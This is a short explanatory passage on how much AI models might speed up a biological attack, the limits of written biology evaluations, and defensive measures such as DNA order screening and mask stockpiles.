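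The usual reply is that laboratory work is the hard part. A beginner with perfect instructions may still contaminate the cells or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong. If an attacker needs two months to plan and ten in the laboratory, the same model shortens the attack only from 12 months to 10.4. Amodei and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how much of an attacker's work a model can speed up.

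Written tests can't show whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work. OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss measured how well the model answered, not whether a beginner could follow the answers in a laboratory. A better test is a trial that compares the laboratory work of beginners who use a model with that of beginners who use only ordinary sources. But the results apply only to the models in the trial. A later model might be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a beginner's description, which would make the beginner's lack of skill less of an obstacle.

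Defenders can also prepare before an attack. Companies can screen DNA orders, and hospitals can store masks without knowing which virus to expect. The masks could save lives while a vaccine is being developed, but somebody has to pay for them in advance.
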